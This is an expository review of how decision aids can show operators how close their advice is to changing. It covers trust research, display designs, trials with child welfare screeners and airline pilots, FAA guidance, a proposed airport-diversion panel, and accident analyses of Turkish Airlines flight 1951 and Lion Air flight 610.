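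In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared proxy tasks, in which people predict what an AI will decide, with actual tasks, in which people make the decision with the AI's help. Results on the proxy tasks did not predict results on the actual tasks. In the actual tasks, people's opinions of the system did not predict how well they performed with it.

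Trust is also a poor predictor of agreement. Across the Caskade experiments, the correlation between students' trust and how often they followed the advice ranged from 0.45 to 0.67, so trust accounted for only 20% to 45% of the variation in agreement (the square of the correlation). Even these figures may be too high, because students rated their trust after the task and could have inferred it from how often they had followed the aid. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens that found no significant correlation between trust and dependence among individuals. Operators may follow an aid they distrust because they are overloaded, or ignore one they consider excellent because they are confident in themselves.

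Researchers also have to decide what counts as a correct decision. In eight of the Caskade scenarios, the right advice was to stay on course, and following it never caused a collision. In the first experiment, students who followed it passed an average of 33 pixels from the other ship on the screen, while those who turned anyway passed 69 pixels away. Turning looks better if distance is the only measure, but worse if unnecessary detours count against it. A display could lead people towards either choice, so whether it appears to help would depend on the scoring.

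### Distance to change under time pressure

None of these experiments tested a display of how close the advice was to changing with trained operators under time pressure. The students using Caskade had to act within eight seconds, but their display didn't show this and they had no experience at sea. The people who edited defendants' profiles could discover what would change the prediction, but their task had no moving hazard. Pharmer and colleagues suggest that future displays might compare how far apart the ships would pass after each manoeuvre. That would show the navigator the consequences of a choice, but not the point at which the aid would change its advice. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues groups experiments by how people interact with an agent and ends in January 2021, so we can't tell from it whether someone else has run such a test.

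A good test would need to include advice that is wrong, advice that is about to change, and cases where two inputs move together and make the displayed distances misleading. It would also need more operators than most laboratories can recruit. Suppose pilots follow wrong advice 60% of the time and a display lowers this to 40%. An experimenter would need about 97 cases of wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If each pilot flies 20 scenarios and the advice is wrong in two of them, that takes about 49 pilots per group, and more if the same pilot tends to respond the same way both times. Making the advice wrong more often would reduce the number of pilots needed, but they would soon learn to distrust an aid that fails far more often than a real one.

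## Interface designs and trials with intended users

A pilot in a holding pattern has no time to work out how close the advice is to changing, so the display has to show it. Designers have five main ways of showing sensitivity, several of which they developed for engineers and data scientists, who have time to study a chart. Trials with intended users, such as child welfare screeners and airline pilots, are less common, but they show what these users look at and what confuses them.

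### Five ways to show sensitivity

In the simplest design, the user changes an input with a slider, and the software reruns the system and immediately shows the result. In the airport example, raising A's weather score shrinks B's lead until the advice switches to A. The real value should stay on the screen beside the trial value, or the pilot may later mistake one for the other.

The What-If Tool, which Wexler and colleagues built at Google for people who test machine-learning models, lets the user edit one case and run the model again. It can also find the most similar case in the data that received a different prediction. That case may differ in several inputs, so it doesn't show how much any single input would have to change to reverse the prediction. Users who change inputs themselves, whether in this tool or with a slider, learn only about the changes they think to try.

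A tornado chart shows users how much each input affects the output without their having to ask. The designer gives each input a plausible low and high value, and the software calculates the output at both while holding the other inputs fixed. Each input gets a horizontal bar that runs from one result to the other. The longest bar goes at the top, which gives the chart its funnel shape. Suppose that over the next 20 minutes B's weather score could range from 65 to 72 and A's from 78 to 82. B's lead would then range from 1 to 5.2 points in the bar for B's weather and from 2.8 to 5.2 in the bar for A's. If a bar crosses zero, that input alone could make A the higher-scoring airport.

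If the aircraft spends those 20 minutes holding, its fuel margin will fall from 45 minutes to 25 and the advice will switch to A. The chart still looks reassuring because neither bar crosses zero. Fuel has no bar because it changes the recommendation without changing the lead. A tornado chart can therefore fail to show a limit or a switch if the designer plots the wrong output.

The results of a sweep can be shown as a curve of the advice against one input, where the fuel limit appears as a step. Many analysis tools draw a partial dependence plot, which is a curve averaged over a large set of cases. If the scores favour B on half of all flights, the averaged curve for the share of flights sent to B steps from 0 to 0.5. The pilot needs the curve for a single flight, which either steps all the way from A to B or stays flat. Prospector, by Krause and colleagues, lets a user examine one case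 as well as the overall pattern. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes Prospector as a system for data scientists with interactive explanations of both kinds.

Someone who only needs to know when the advice will change can use a reversal marker, which shows that point without the rest of the curve. The display draws a scale for each input, with a dot at the present value and a tick where the advice changes. The gap between them shows how far the input can move before the advice changes. An input needs two ticks if the advice changes when the input goes either too high or too low, and none if no possible value would change the advice.

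The fifth design, linked plots, handles many inputs changing together. The Influence Explorer, which Tweedie, Spence and colleagues developed in the 1990s for engineering design, runs a model many times with randomly chosen settings, then draws a histogram for each setting and each outcome. When the user sets limits on an outcome, every histogram highlights the runs that satisfy them, so the user can see which combinations of settings produced those runs. An airline could use such plots to choose the advisor's weights and fuel limit, but the plots take too long to read in a cockpit.

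| Display | What it shows | How the fuel margin appears at 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | The result at a value the user picks | Nothing happens until the user drags it below 30 |
| Tornado chart of B's lead | The effect of a plausible change | No bar |
| Curve of the advice | The result at every value of one input | A flat line with a step at 30 |
| Reversal marker | The value at which the advice changes | A tick at 30 |
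| Linked plots | The results of many runs at once | All runs below 30 end in A |

### Child welfare screeners

Zytek and colleagues gave a slider-like tool and several alternatives to people who decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse. They worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county. A team there spends five to ten minutes on a case, mostly reviewing the details. The county was introducing a statistical model trained on 461 inputs, including the ages of the child and parents and the outcomes of earlier reports. The model estimates how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years and converts the estimate to a score from 1 to 20.

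In a practice session with the score alone, three teams each reviewed seven to nine past cases. They tended to disregard the score when it contradicted their own view. One team said they didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately.

The researchers then designed a tool called Sibyl. Its main screen listed the inputs, each with a bar showing its contribution to the risk score, calculated with SHAP. Red bars marked inputs that raised the score, and blue bars marked inputs that lowered it. A second screen, the sandbox, let a screener change up to four inputs and see the new score. The sandbox also listed the score that would result from reversing each true-or-false input. Other screens showed which inputs mattered most to the model overall and how input values were distributed among past cases with the same score.

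After a first test with 12 data and social scientists, 13 screeners used Sibyl on up to seven cases each, for 73 analyses in total. After each case, they marked which screens had helped.

| Screen | Case analyses in which screeners found it helpful |
|---|---|
| Contributions | 91.8% |
| Distribution of inputs in past cases | 20.5% |
| Sandbox | 16.4% |
| Overall importance | 0% |

The contributions clearly did best, but the comparison favored them because they were on the default screen and screeners had to leave it to try anything else. Zytek and colleagues suggest that screeners had little time for a second screen and that the sandbox is useful only to someone with a specific question. They also suggest that the list of reversals was partly redundant with the contribution bars.

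That last explanation is only partly right. Suppose a model is a weighted sum, and a factor with a weight of 2 is present in 5% of cases. For a child with the factor, its contribution relative to the average case is 2 × (1 − 0.05), or 1.9, which is close to the 2 by which reversing it would lower the sum. For a child without the factor, its contribution is only 2 × (0 − 0.05), or −0.1, but reversing it would raise the sum by 2. A screener who suspects that the record has missed an earlier placement in care needs to know about that increase of 2, but the contribution bars would show only the −0.1.

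From the start, the screeners worried that colleagues would take the sandbox as advice on what to change in a child's life, although the model had learned only correlations. They thought the sandbox would be more useful to supervisors reviewing past decisions.

Their complaints about the contribution screen led to several changes:

- It listed all the inputs, many with weights at or near zero. The final version shows ten unless the user asks for more.
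- Some inputs overlapped. The child's age appeared once as a number and again as a set of age bands, and one could have a large bar while the other had almost none. In the sandbox, changing one left the other as it was. The researchers merged these inputs and added up their contributions.
- Screeners found "true" and "false" hard to interpret. The final version uses plain statements, such as one that the child does not have siblings.

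Merging solved a problem with the model's internal design, but some contributions remained puzzling. A large blue bar implied that a child was safer because both parents' dates of birth were missing, which one screener couldn't believe. Such a bar describes the model accurately but will mislead a user who reads it as a fact about the family.

The most common reason screeners gave for trusting the score was that it agreed with their own judgment (10 answers). Three of those who distrusted it said the model had left out something crucial, for instance that the matter was one for the police. These answers fit the laboratory evidence that people project their own way of judging onto a system. The trial didn't measure whether Sibyl improved screening decisions. Its case descriptions were real, but the researchers paired them with artificial input values for privacy, so there were no outcomes to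 compare the decisions with. The artificial values may also explain the contradictions some screeners noticed between the tool and the report.

### Pilots choosing where to divert

Pilots have tested displays that come closer to the airport advisor. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines and put them in a flight simulator with a diversion aid on a tablet. The aid listed nearby airports in a table with their runways, weather, flying time and remaining fuel. Each pilot used one of four versions, with eight pilots per version:

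- the table alone
- the table with up to three recommended airports, shown once an emergency began
- the table with highlights that were also available during normal flight, and no recommendations
- highlights during normal flight, followed by recommendations in an emergency

A yellow highlight meant that an airport barely met a criterion, such as a minimum amount of fuel on arrival, and a red one meant that it failed. The recommendations came from a weighted sum in which missing a criterion lowered an airport's score more than exceeding it raised the score. Pilots could edit the criteria and see the ranking change. The highlights did not show how much an input would have to change to alter the recommendation.

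In the third of three scenarios, a power cut closed Hamburg airport, and the aid recommended Hanover. The aid did not account for traffic, although many other flights would also be heading there. The researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table. Pilots who asked about traffic learned that Hanover was running out of room.

| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
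|---|---|
| Table alone | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Highlights | 4 of 8 |
| Highlights and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between the first two versions was statistically significant (p = 0.02, one-sided), and its size is very uncertain because each group had only eight pilots. None of the four versions showed traffic, yet seven of the eight pilots with the plain table avoided Hanover, and five of them cited traffic. So leaving traffic off the screen didn't by itself make pilots forget it. The recommendation seems to have stopped many of the pilots who saw it from looking further. Only two pilots in that group thought of traffic, and both were among the three who considered airports without regard to the aid's ranking.

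A label such as "not used by the advisor" would be most valuable for an input like traffic. Telling pilots beforehand what the aid left out was not enough. No version had a permanent row for traffic, so we don't know whether one would have worked better.

The highlights caused a different problem. In the same scenario, the aid marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, which was a good choice. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runways as harmless or didn't mention them. Many pilots with highlights also considered the runways harmless but found the red hard to ignore. One said he had looked at Hanover partly because of the red. Marking a failed criterion in colour suggests that the failure matters to the decision, even when it doesn't.

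The aid saved time only in the engine-failure scenario, where pilots with any of the three assisted versions decided on average 85 to 119 seconds sooner than those with the plain table, although the smallest of these differences was not quite significant. There was no such advantage in the medical emergency, where most pilots just checked the nearest airport, or after the airport closure, when they had plenty of time.

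In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was having so much information in one place, though six found the amount overwhelming. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what the system took into account, for example whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only four asked how it weighted the criteria, and three asked why it had recommended a particular airport. These questions matter for the design of a sensitivity display because pilots who don't know what the fuel figure includes can't make use of how far it would have to move to change the advice, even if that number is accurate.

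### Checking NASA's flight planner

*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, describes a NASA experiment with a planner that gave its reasons in words. Twelve experienced airline pilots played a ground operator who diverts aircraft in trouble. Each pilot worked under time pressure through six scenarios, each with six aircraft. The planner recommended a runway for each aircraft, based on factors such as distance, weather, runway length and crosswind.

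The pilots saw three versions of the planner's message. The first gave only the recommendation and basic facts about the runway. The second added the chance of landing successfully at the first attempt, such as 55%. The third also explained the factors behind that figure for the flight to the airport, the approach and the landing. The best available option had at least an 80% chance of success for half of the aircraft and at most a 65% chance for the rest.

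Pilots trusted the third version most and the first least. They looked up the weather broadcasts or approach charts behind a recommendation in 62% to 65% of cases with the first version and 28% to 44% with the other two. With those two, they also investigated other airports less often, but only when the recommended landing was likely to succeed.

| Share of cases in which pilots investigated other airports | Recommendation only | With chance of success | With chance and reasons |
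|---|---|---|---|
| High chance of success | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| Low chance of success | 73% | 76% | 78% |

Almost all of the change in behaviour came from the percentage. Adding the reasons made no clear difference to how often pilots checked the planner's data or looked for alternatives. Seeing "55%" is a more obvious cue to look for something better than reading a sentence about crosswinds on the approach. The reasons included the factors but not the point at which any of them would have changed the recommendation.

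Less checking did no harm here because, by the planner's calculations, there was never a better option, so the experiment can't show whether pilots who had stopped checking would have caught a mistake. According to the abstract, pilots also agreed with the planner more often when it explained more, but in the results, agreement was high throughout, from 73% to 95%, and the effect of the message was not statistically significant.

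Many of the pilots complained that they had to open too many menus to evaluate a recommendation, and wanted weather reports and charts to appear beside it. Even with the fullest explanations, one pilot did not form an accurate mental model of the planner. When asked afterwards how to improve it, he proposed a way of making decisions that was effectively the one it already used.

### Letting operators change the weights

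Before the NASA experiment, two expert pilots who tried out the scenarios asked for control over how much the planner weighted factors such as crosswind and airport facilities. An operator could also learn what the system responds to by using such controls. Some of Zhang and colleagues' pilots used the editable criteria in this way, relaxing or deleting them until the aid recommended the airport they favoured.

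Pilots who got the aid to recommend their chosen airport by changing its criteria took the result as confirmation of their choice. They had learned which criteria counted against it, but the recommendation was no longer independent evidence, because they had adjusted the criteria to produce it. One pilot couldn't get his airport recommended whatever he changed, so he reconsidered. His failure was more informative than the others' successes because it showed that his choice did badly under any criteria he considered reasonable.

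Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested a similar form of control in 2012, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. Participants supervised a simulated team of unmanned vehicles whose planner scored possible schedules against several objectives. One version of the interface let the operator choose a single objective for the planner to pursue. Another let the operator select any combination of objectives, which the planner weighted equally. Participants rated their own performance and confidence highest when they could combine objectives, but their missions did not go significantly better. Many experiments on explanations have found a similar mismatch between users' opinions and their performance.

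In the airport example, only a large change in the weight on weather would reverse the advice. Knowing this helps an airline set the weights, but it doesn't help a pilot predict what the advisor will recommend in the next half-hour, because weights don't change on their own as weather and fuel do. An interface should therefore keep settings, such as these weights, separate from inputs and show clearly when someone has changed a setting from its standard value.

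### What the FAA's guidance asks for

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes a design standard for the systems that its own staff use, such as those for air traffic control. *Automation*, a chapter of the 2003 edition, contains many items that bear on how operators learn what influences a system. Under these items, users should have an adequate mental model of the automation. They should also be able to check its input data, so that they can distinguish bad data from a fault in the calculation. One example is a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft from two kinds of radar. A wrong prediction could come from either radar or from the algorithm that combines their data.

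A section on decision aids is more specific. An aid should:

- state how certain its analysis is, and why
- make the data behind any processed figure visible or available
- give access to the rules it follows
- be able to draw its reasoning and the relationships within the system as a diagram
- offer a short explanation first, with more detail on request

It should also ask users for as little data as possible and show no more than the task requires. Both items support leaving out inputs that neither the system nor the operator needs.

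No item calls for showing how much each input currently affects the advice, or how far an input would have to move to change the advice. An airport advisor could satisfy the items on data and rules and still leave the pilot to work this out. Two items come close. One is that users should be able to visualise the consequences of a decision, but the consequences of flying to B are different from the conditions under which the advisor would stop recommending B. The other is that an aid should notify the user of meaningful events, such as a problem it predicts. A designer could reasonably count an approaching reversal of the advice as such an event, but the chapter doesn't mention this.

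Displaying distances to change would also help with the item on checking inputs. If a pilot suspects that A's weather score is 5 points too low, and the display shows that the score would have to move 6.7 points to change the advice, the pilot can see that this error alone wouldn't change it and can check something else first.

*Human Factors Design Standard* (Ahlstrom, 2016) is a later edition of the FAA's 2003 standard, approved for all of the agency's departments. A report for the FAA (2021) deals with updating the standard's material on automation. Designers should therefore work from the edition in force and treat the 2003 wording as background.

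### A panel for the airport advisor

The following proposed design, which has not been tested, uses reversal markers and is meant to avoid the problems that screeners and pilots reported. Its expected changes are invented and cover the next 20 minutes, when the aircraft will be holding.

The top line of the display gives the advice and the next change to it: "Divert to B. Changes to A in 15 minutes if holding continues." Each input has its own row below that line.

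| Input | Now | Advice changes to A | Expected change | Display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel margin, after reserve | 45 min | below 30 min | down 20 | Amber |
| Weather at A | 80 | above 86.7 | up to 2 higher | Plain |
| Weather at B | 70 | below 63.3 | up to 5 lower | Plain |
| Runway at A | 60 | above 73.3 | up to 3 higher | Plain |
| Runway at B | 80 | below 66.7 | up to 4 lower | Plain |
| Services at A | 50 | above 90 | none | Plain |
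| Services at B | 90 | below 50 | none | Plain |
| Aircraft waiting at B | 20 | not used by the advisor | – | Labelled |

On the screen, each row the advisor uses is a scale with a dot at the present value, a tick where the advice changes and a shaded band for the expected change. A row turns amber when the band reaches the tick. The rule behind the colour is

$$m_i = \frac{\text{distance to change}}{\text{expected change towards the tick}}$$

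and the row is amber when $m_i$ is 1 or less. Fuel has a value of 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. The next lowest is B's weather, at 6.7 ÷ 5, or 1.3. This puts minutes and points on a common scale, which the distances alone can't do. The colour never marks a score as bad in itself, so a wet runway that can't change the advice would stay plain.

Fuel is an inactive input with a nearby threshold. Its row reads "No effect now. Below 30 minutes: A, whatever the scores." The first sentence keeps the pilot from thinking that each minute lost weakens the case for B, and the second keeps the pilot from reading "no effect now" as "never used". Once fuel falls below 30 minutes, the six score rows turn grey and read "No effect while fuel is under 30 minutes." If A already had the higher total, the fuel row would have no tick.

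Each row changes one input at a time, which is unrealistic in bad weather. Seven inputs form 21 pairs, too many to list, so the panel has a short section for named events that change several inputs together. Rain at B only could lower B's weather score by 5 and its runway score by 4. B's lead would drop by 3 + 1.2 = 4.2 points and the advice would change to A, although the separate rows for weather and runway are both plain, so this event gets an amber row. The row for equal rain at both airports would stay plain because the changes cancel out. Someone has to choose the events in advance, ideally with forecasters and pilots, and the panel won't show any combination they didn't think of.

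The panel should recalculate whenever a reading arrives, but it doesn't need to redraw each time. If it redraws every $T$ minutes and an input changes at a rate $r$, the displayed distance can be wrong by as much as $rT$. With a redraw every 10 seconds, the fuel figure is never more than 10 seconds out of date. Weather reports arrive much less often, so their rows should show the report's age instead of appearing to update continuously.

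Flicker comes mainly from readings that hover near a limit. Suppose B's weather alternates between 68 and 69. The distance to change then alternates between 4.7 and 5.7, and $m_i$ between 0.93 and 1.13, so the row would switch between amber and plain with every reading. The usual remedy is to use separate limits for switching on and off. If the row turns amber at 1 but becomes plain only above 1.25, it stays amber throughout. The panel must never apply separate limits to the advice or the fuel limit, or it would contradict the advisor. If the two totals are so close that the advice keeps switching, the top line should show that the airports are within a point of each other.

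The rows always stay in the same order. The FAA's chapter recommends showing important events in the same place on a display, because users find them more easily. It also recommends briefly highlighting changed data after an update. The panel could do this with a thin outline, so that the pilot doesn't confuse the highlight with amber.

Giving each input a fixed row is practical for seven inputs but not for the 461 in the child welfare model, so Sibyl showed the ten with the largest contributions. In the airport advisor, the same rule could leave fuel off the display 15 minutes before fuel reverses the advice, because its contribution to B's lead is zero. Designers of a panel for a large system should instead choose the rows by $m_i$ and keep a fixed row for any input that can override all the others.

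## Accident investigations and experience with deployed systems

In the airport example, the fuel margin overrides all the scores once it falls below 30 minutes. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a height reading had a similarly decisive effect on the engines, but the pilots' manuals didn't explain which of the aircraft's two radio altimeters supplied it. The Boeing 737-800 crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on 25 February 2009. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots.

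The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010). Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), part of the same investigation, examines what the pilots could have known and noticed. The two reports agree on most of the facts but give different weight to the pilots' beliefs and to their failure to watch the airspeed.

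### One altimeter for the autothrottle

A radio altimeter measures height above the ground by timing a radio echo. On this aircraft, the left altimeter supplied the captain's display and the left autopilot, and the right altimeter supplied the first officer's display and the right autopilot. The autothrottle, which controls engine power by moving the thrust levers, used the left altimeter whichever autopilot was flying. It switched to the right one only if the left system detected a fault in itself. Dekker slightly overstates this by writing that the autothrottle always used the left altimeter, but the exception made no difference on this flight.

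It made no difference because the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet and labelled the reading usable. An altimeter reads between −2 and −6 feet when the aircraft is on the ground, so −8 is impossible in practice, but it was within the range the altimeter's computer accepted. Thales, which made the computer, argued that it had worked correctly and that the radio signal might have leaked directly from the transmitting antenna to the receiving one. The investigators agreed that such a leak was theoretically possible but never established the cause.

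Just before touchdown, the autothrottle normally goes into a mode called "retard flare", which reduces engine thrust to idle. The table shows the main conditions for this mode and when flight 1951 met them, in local time.

| Condition | When it was met |
|---|---|
| Height from the left altimeter below 27 feet | −8 feet on the captain's display at 10:23:43 |
| Wing flaps at position 15 or more | About 10:23:49 |
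| Autopilot no longer holding a fixed altitude | 10:24:13 |

At 10:24:13, the aircraft was at 2,000 feet, and the crew told the autopilot to start descending. About a second later, the autothrottle entered retard flare mode. Until then, the autothrottle had not been acting on the left altimeter's height, so an error of 2,000 feet had no effect on thrust. The crew's change of autopilot mode made the reading determine thrust, although the reading itself hadn't changed. If the crew had checked the engines a minute earlier to see whether the faulty reading affected them, they would have concluded that it was harmless.

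### What pilots could learn from the manuals

The first officer was flying with the right autopilot. Dekker reviewed Boeing's manuals and training software to find out what a pilot would conclude about this arrangement. According to the manual, each of two independent radio altimeters supplies its own flight control computer. According to the training software, the autothrottle acts on commands from a flight control computer, but the software illustrated this only with the left computer in charge. A careful reader would infer that the autothrottle depends on the right altimeter when the right computer is in charge, but only the autopilot does.

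The Dutch Safety Board also concluded that pilots' mental models of the automation were incomplete or even incorrect, because it found no explanation of the connection in any 737 manual or training document for pilots. The connection was left over from the original 737, whose designers gave priority to the captain's instruments.

Experience would rarely have corrected the mistake. As long as the two altimeters agree, a pilot who believes the autothrottle uses the right-hand one will predict the same thrust as a pilot who knows it uses the left. The captain had flown 737s for nearly 11,000 hours, but the altimeters would have agreed for most of that time, so he could not have learned from those hours which one the autothrottle used.

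Boeing knew about the connection, and in 2004 it added a warning to the guide that crews and mechanics consult before a flight if equipment is out of order. If a radio altimeter was not working, crews were not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for approach and landing. But the crew of flight 1951 had no reason to open this guide, because nobody had reported a fault before departure. The handbook for problems in flight had no equivalent procedure. Boeing told the investigators that a checklist for use in flight needs a readily identifiable failure to start from, and that this fault gave no alert. The Dutch Safety Board accepted that the handbook might be the wrong place, but thought Boeing should have informed pilots in some other way, such as a bulletin.

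After the accident, Boeing issued a bulletin explaining that the autothrottle on some 737s uses the left altimeter regardless of which autopilot is on. Dekker objects that a pilot had no way of knowing whether a particular aircraft was one of them. According to SKYbrary's *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009*, a summary of the accident for aviation professionals, a modification was available that blocked the retard mode when the altimeters differed by more than 20 feet. It worked only with one manufacturer's equipment, which about a quarter of the airline's 52 aircraft of this type had. A pilot's belief about the autothrottle could therefore be right for one day's aircraft but wrong for the next day's.

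### Nine minutes of warnings

The faulty altimeter affected several systems before it affected the engines. The flight recorder shows false readings from shortly after take-off in Istanbul. During the approach to Amsterdam, the crew encountered these symptoms:

- From 10:15, at about 8,000 feet, a horn sounded several times to warn that the landing gear was not down.
- At 10:22:59, the crew tried to engage the left autopilot alongside the right one. The left one would not engage and the right one disconnected, so they had to switch it back on.
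- After 10:24:09, the bars that guide the pilot's steering disappeared from the captain's display.
- During the landing checklist, an amber fault light and a green "armed" light for the speed brakes came on together.

A pilot who knew which systems used the left altimeter could have explained all of these, but without that knowledge they looked like separate faults. The manual described the horn as a warning about landing with the wheels up and did not mention altimeter faults. The horn also stopped once the crew lowered the landing gear, which would have suggested that the problem was over.

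The pilots suspected the altimeter. Between two soundings of the horn, the captain said "radio altimeter". At 10:24:36, a third pilot, on board to watch over the training flight, told him they had a radio altimeter failure. The captain replied "okay" in Turkish and then called the control tower. By then, the engines had been going to idle for more than 20 seconds because of that failure.

Dekker takes the reply as a sign that the captain thought the right autopilot protected them from the fault in the left altimeter. This is plausible, but the captain was about to make a radio call and may just have been acknowledging the remark. SKYbrary suggests that he may have been unconcerned because such faults were common at the airline. We can't tell from the recording which explanation is right. If he had said that the right altimeter controlled the thrust, that would have been direct evidence of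 a false belief.

### How the aircraft lost speed

Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway late and kept it at 2,000 feet, so it was above the glide path, the sloping radio beam that guides aircraft down. The crew had to descend and slow down at the same time, which required idle thrust. For about 75 seconds, the autothrottle provided it, though for the wrong reason. The autothrottle should then have added thrust to hold the selected speed, but it kept the engines at idle. Meanwhile, the right autopilot was receiving the correct height from the right altimeter and raised the nose to follow the glide path, which slowed the aircraft further.

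The Dutch Safety Board lists the signs that something was wrong, timed from when the aircraft left 2,000 feet.

| Approximate time | Sign |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | "RETARD" appears on both pilots' displays in place of the speed mode |
| 60 seconds | The thrust levers stay at idle after the crew fully extends the flaps |
| 85 seconds | The nose rises above its usual angle for an approach |
| 90 seconds | The frame around the airspeed turns amber and flashes |

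The word "RETARD" was ambiguous because 737 pilots also see it during an ordinary descent, as this crew had about five minutes earlier. In an ordinary descent, the autothrottle later leaves that mode, lets the pilot move the thrust levers by hand and prevents the speed from falling too low. In retard flare mode, it does not prevent low speed, and it pulls the levers back if the pilot pushes them forward. Degani and Heymann's formal check is designed to find this kind of fault, where one indication stands for two states in which the same action has different results.

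An expert could still have noticed that "RETARD" was the wrong label. The crew had selected a mode in which the autothrottle normally displays "MCP SPD", meaning that it is holding the selected speed. Dekker thinks a first officer on his 17th training flight with passengers was unlikely to know this. Inexperience is a weaker excuse for the captain, who was also an instructor. But pilots often fail to look at these mode labels, according to research that both reports cite.

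The sign from the thrust levers was hard to notice for a different reason. Their position was right at first and became a problem only when they later failed to move. Dekker calls this a "non-event" because nothing happened when something should have. He argues that people are bad at noticing such absences, especially when they have no reason to expect a failure.

At 10:25:23, the aircraft slowed below its selected speed of 144 knots at a height of about 750 feet. About 15 seconds later, it had slowed to 126 knots and the airspeed frame began to flash. It slowed to 107 knots in another 9 seconds, so the rate of deceleration rose from roughly 1.2 knots per second to 2.1. During this time, the captain and first officer were going through the landing checklist, and the third pilot was telling the cabin crew to sit down.

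At 10:25:47, at 460 feet, the control columns began to shake to warn of an approaching stall, in which the wings no longer provide enough lift. One of the pilots, probably the first officer, pushed the thrust levers about halfway forward. The captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. Nine seconds passed between the start of the warning and full thrust. Boeing estimated that recovery from the stall needed 500 to 800 feet of height, but the aircraft had no more than 450 feet left. In simulator tests, crews could recover if they applied full thrust as soon as the warning began.

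### A false belief or a failure to watch the speed?

The Dutch Safety Board concluded that the aircraft slowed until it stalled because the crew failed to monitor the airspeed and nose angle, and that they then didn't carry out the recovery correctly. It also concluded that they couldn't have known what the altimeter fault meant for the autothrottle. These findings are compatible because a pilot needs to understand how the altimeter affects the autothrottle to predict that the engines will stay at idle, but only needs to read the airspeed indicator to see that the aircraft is too slow.

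Dekker objects to explaining the accident by what the pilots should have done, because investigators know which of the many cockpit readings mattered and the crew didn't. He distinguishes information that was physically present from information that people could realistically pick up while doing several other things. By this standard, the airspeed was available but hard to observe. It appeared on a moving vertical scale, which takes more attention to read than the needle of an old round dial. The pilots were also looking at the checklist items and possibly outside for the runway lights.

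His argument is most convincing for the 75 seconds when the speed fell as the crew expected, and it explains less about the end of the approach. The Dutch Safety Board states that it isn't clear why the crew failed to notice the loss of speed in about the last 25 seconds. Pilots who wrongly believe the autothrottle will hold the speed have a reason to check it less often, but the crew's job still required them to check. The checklist, the training duties and the design of the speed scale may have contributed as much as the false belief.

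The crew could also have avoided the accident without understanding the automation. Under the airline's rules, they had to abandon any approach in cloud or poor visibility that was not stable by 1,000 feet. At that height, the flaps were not fully extended, the engines were at idle and the checklist was incomplete. Pressing the go-around button, which commands the engines to climb power, would have allowed the flight to continue safely even if all three pilots still believed the right altimeter controlled the thrust.

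Dekker replies that crews judge continuously whether they can complete an approach, and that the early signs in this case were reassuring. He also denies that the approach was rushed, because the crew had lowered the landing gear early and had little left to do. SKYbrary calls it rushed and treats the late checklist as a sign that the workload was too much for the captain. Both interpretations rely on the same recording, in which nobody complains of being rushed or discusses going around.

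### Other crews with the same fault

In a statement on its findings, the Dutch Safety Board (2010) said that, apart from this accident, crews with similar altimeter problems had always managed to solve them. Lacagnina (2010), in *Automation at Odds*, reports that the accident aircraft had entered retard flare mode too early on each of the two days before the crash. The investigators also learned of four similar incidents elsewhere, in which the crews disconnected the autothrottle and landed without further trouble.

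These crews probably had the same gap in their knowledge, since Boeing's pilot manuals didn't cover the connection. If so, the false belief alone was not enough to cause a crash, though this crash may not have happened without it. A crew that knew about the connection could have disconnected the autothrottle after the first horn, nine minutes before the engines went to idle.

The earlier incidents also gave crews a better chance to notice the fault. In two cases from 2003, the autothrottle entered retard flare mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. Boeing reviewed these cases in 2004 and concluded that there was no safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to intervene in time. On flight 1951, the autothrottle entered the mode at 2,000 feet, so the crew also had enough height to recover. But they needed to descend and slow down, which made the loss of thrust look normal until much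 of that height was gone. The earlier safe landings showed only that pilots could recover when the loss of thrust was obvious.

### The *Royal Majesty* and Lion Air flight 610

In 1995, an antenna cable came loose on the *Royal Majesty*, and the ship lost its satellite signal and began navigating by dead reckoning without the crew's knowledge. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions as if they came from satellites, and the ship ended up about 17 miles off course. The receiver displayed "DR", but the letters were small and the officers didn't notice them. As on flight 1951, a system accepted a bad value because nothing had marked it as bad, and the crew relied on the result.

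Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, had a new function called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically if the angle between the wings and the oncoming air was too large. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On this flight it used the left sensor, which read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

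The pilots of flight 610 had no belief about which sensor controlled MCAS because they didn't know MCAS existed. They noticed its effects at once but didn't understand the cause. The captain repeatedly brought the nose back up, so a failure to monitor is a much weaker explanation here than on flight 1951. However, the crew of the aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault without knowing about MCAS either. They switched off the electric motor MCAS used to move the tail and completed the flight by trimming the aircraft by hand.

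### Settings on insulin pumps

The same question about settings arises with automated insulin delivery. These systems combine an insulin pump, a sensor that measures glucose every few minutes, and software that adjusts the dose. Most users have type 1 diabetes, and they usually still enter how much carbohydrate they are about to eat. Each pump also has a manual mode, in which the user's own settings determine the background dose.

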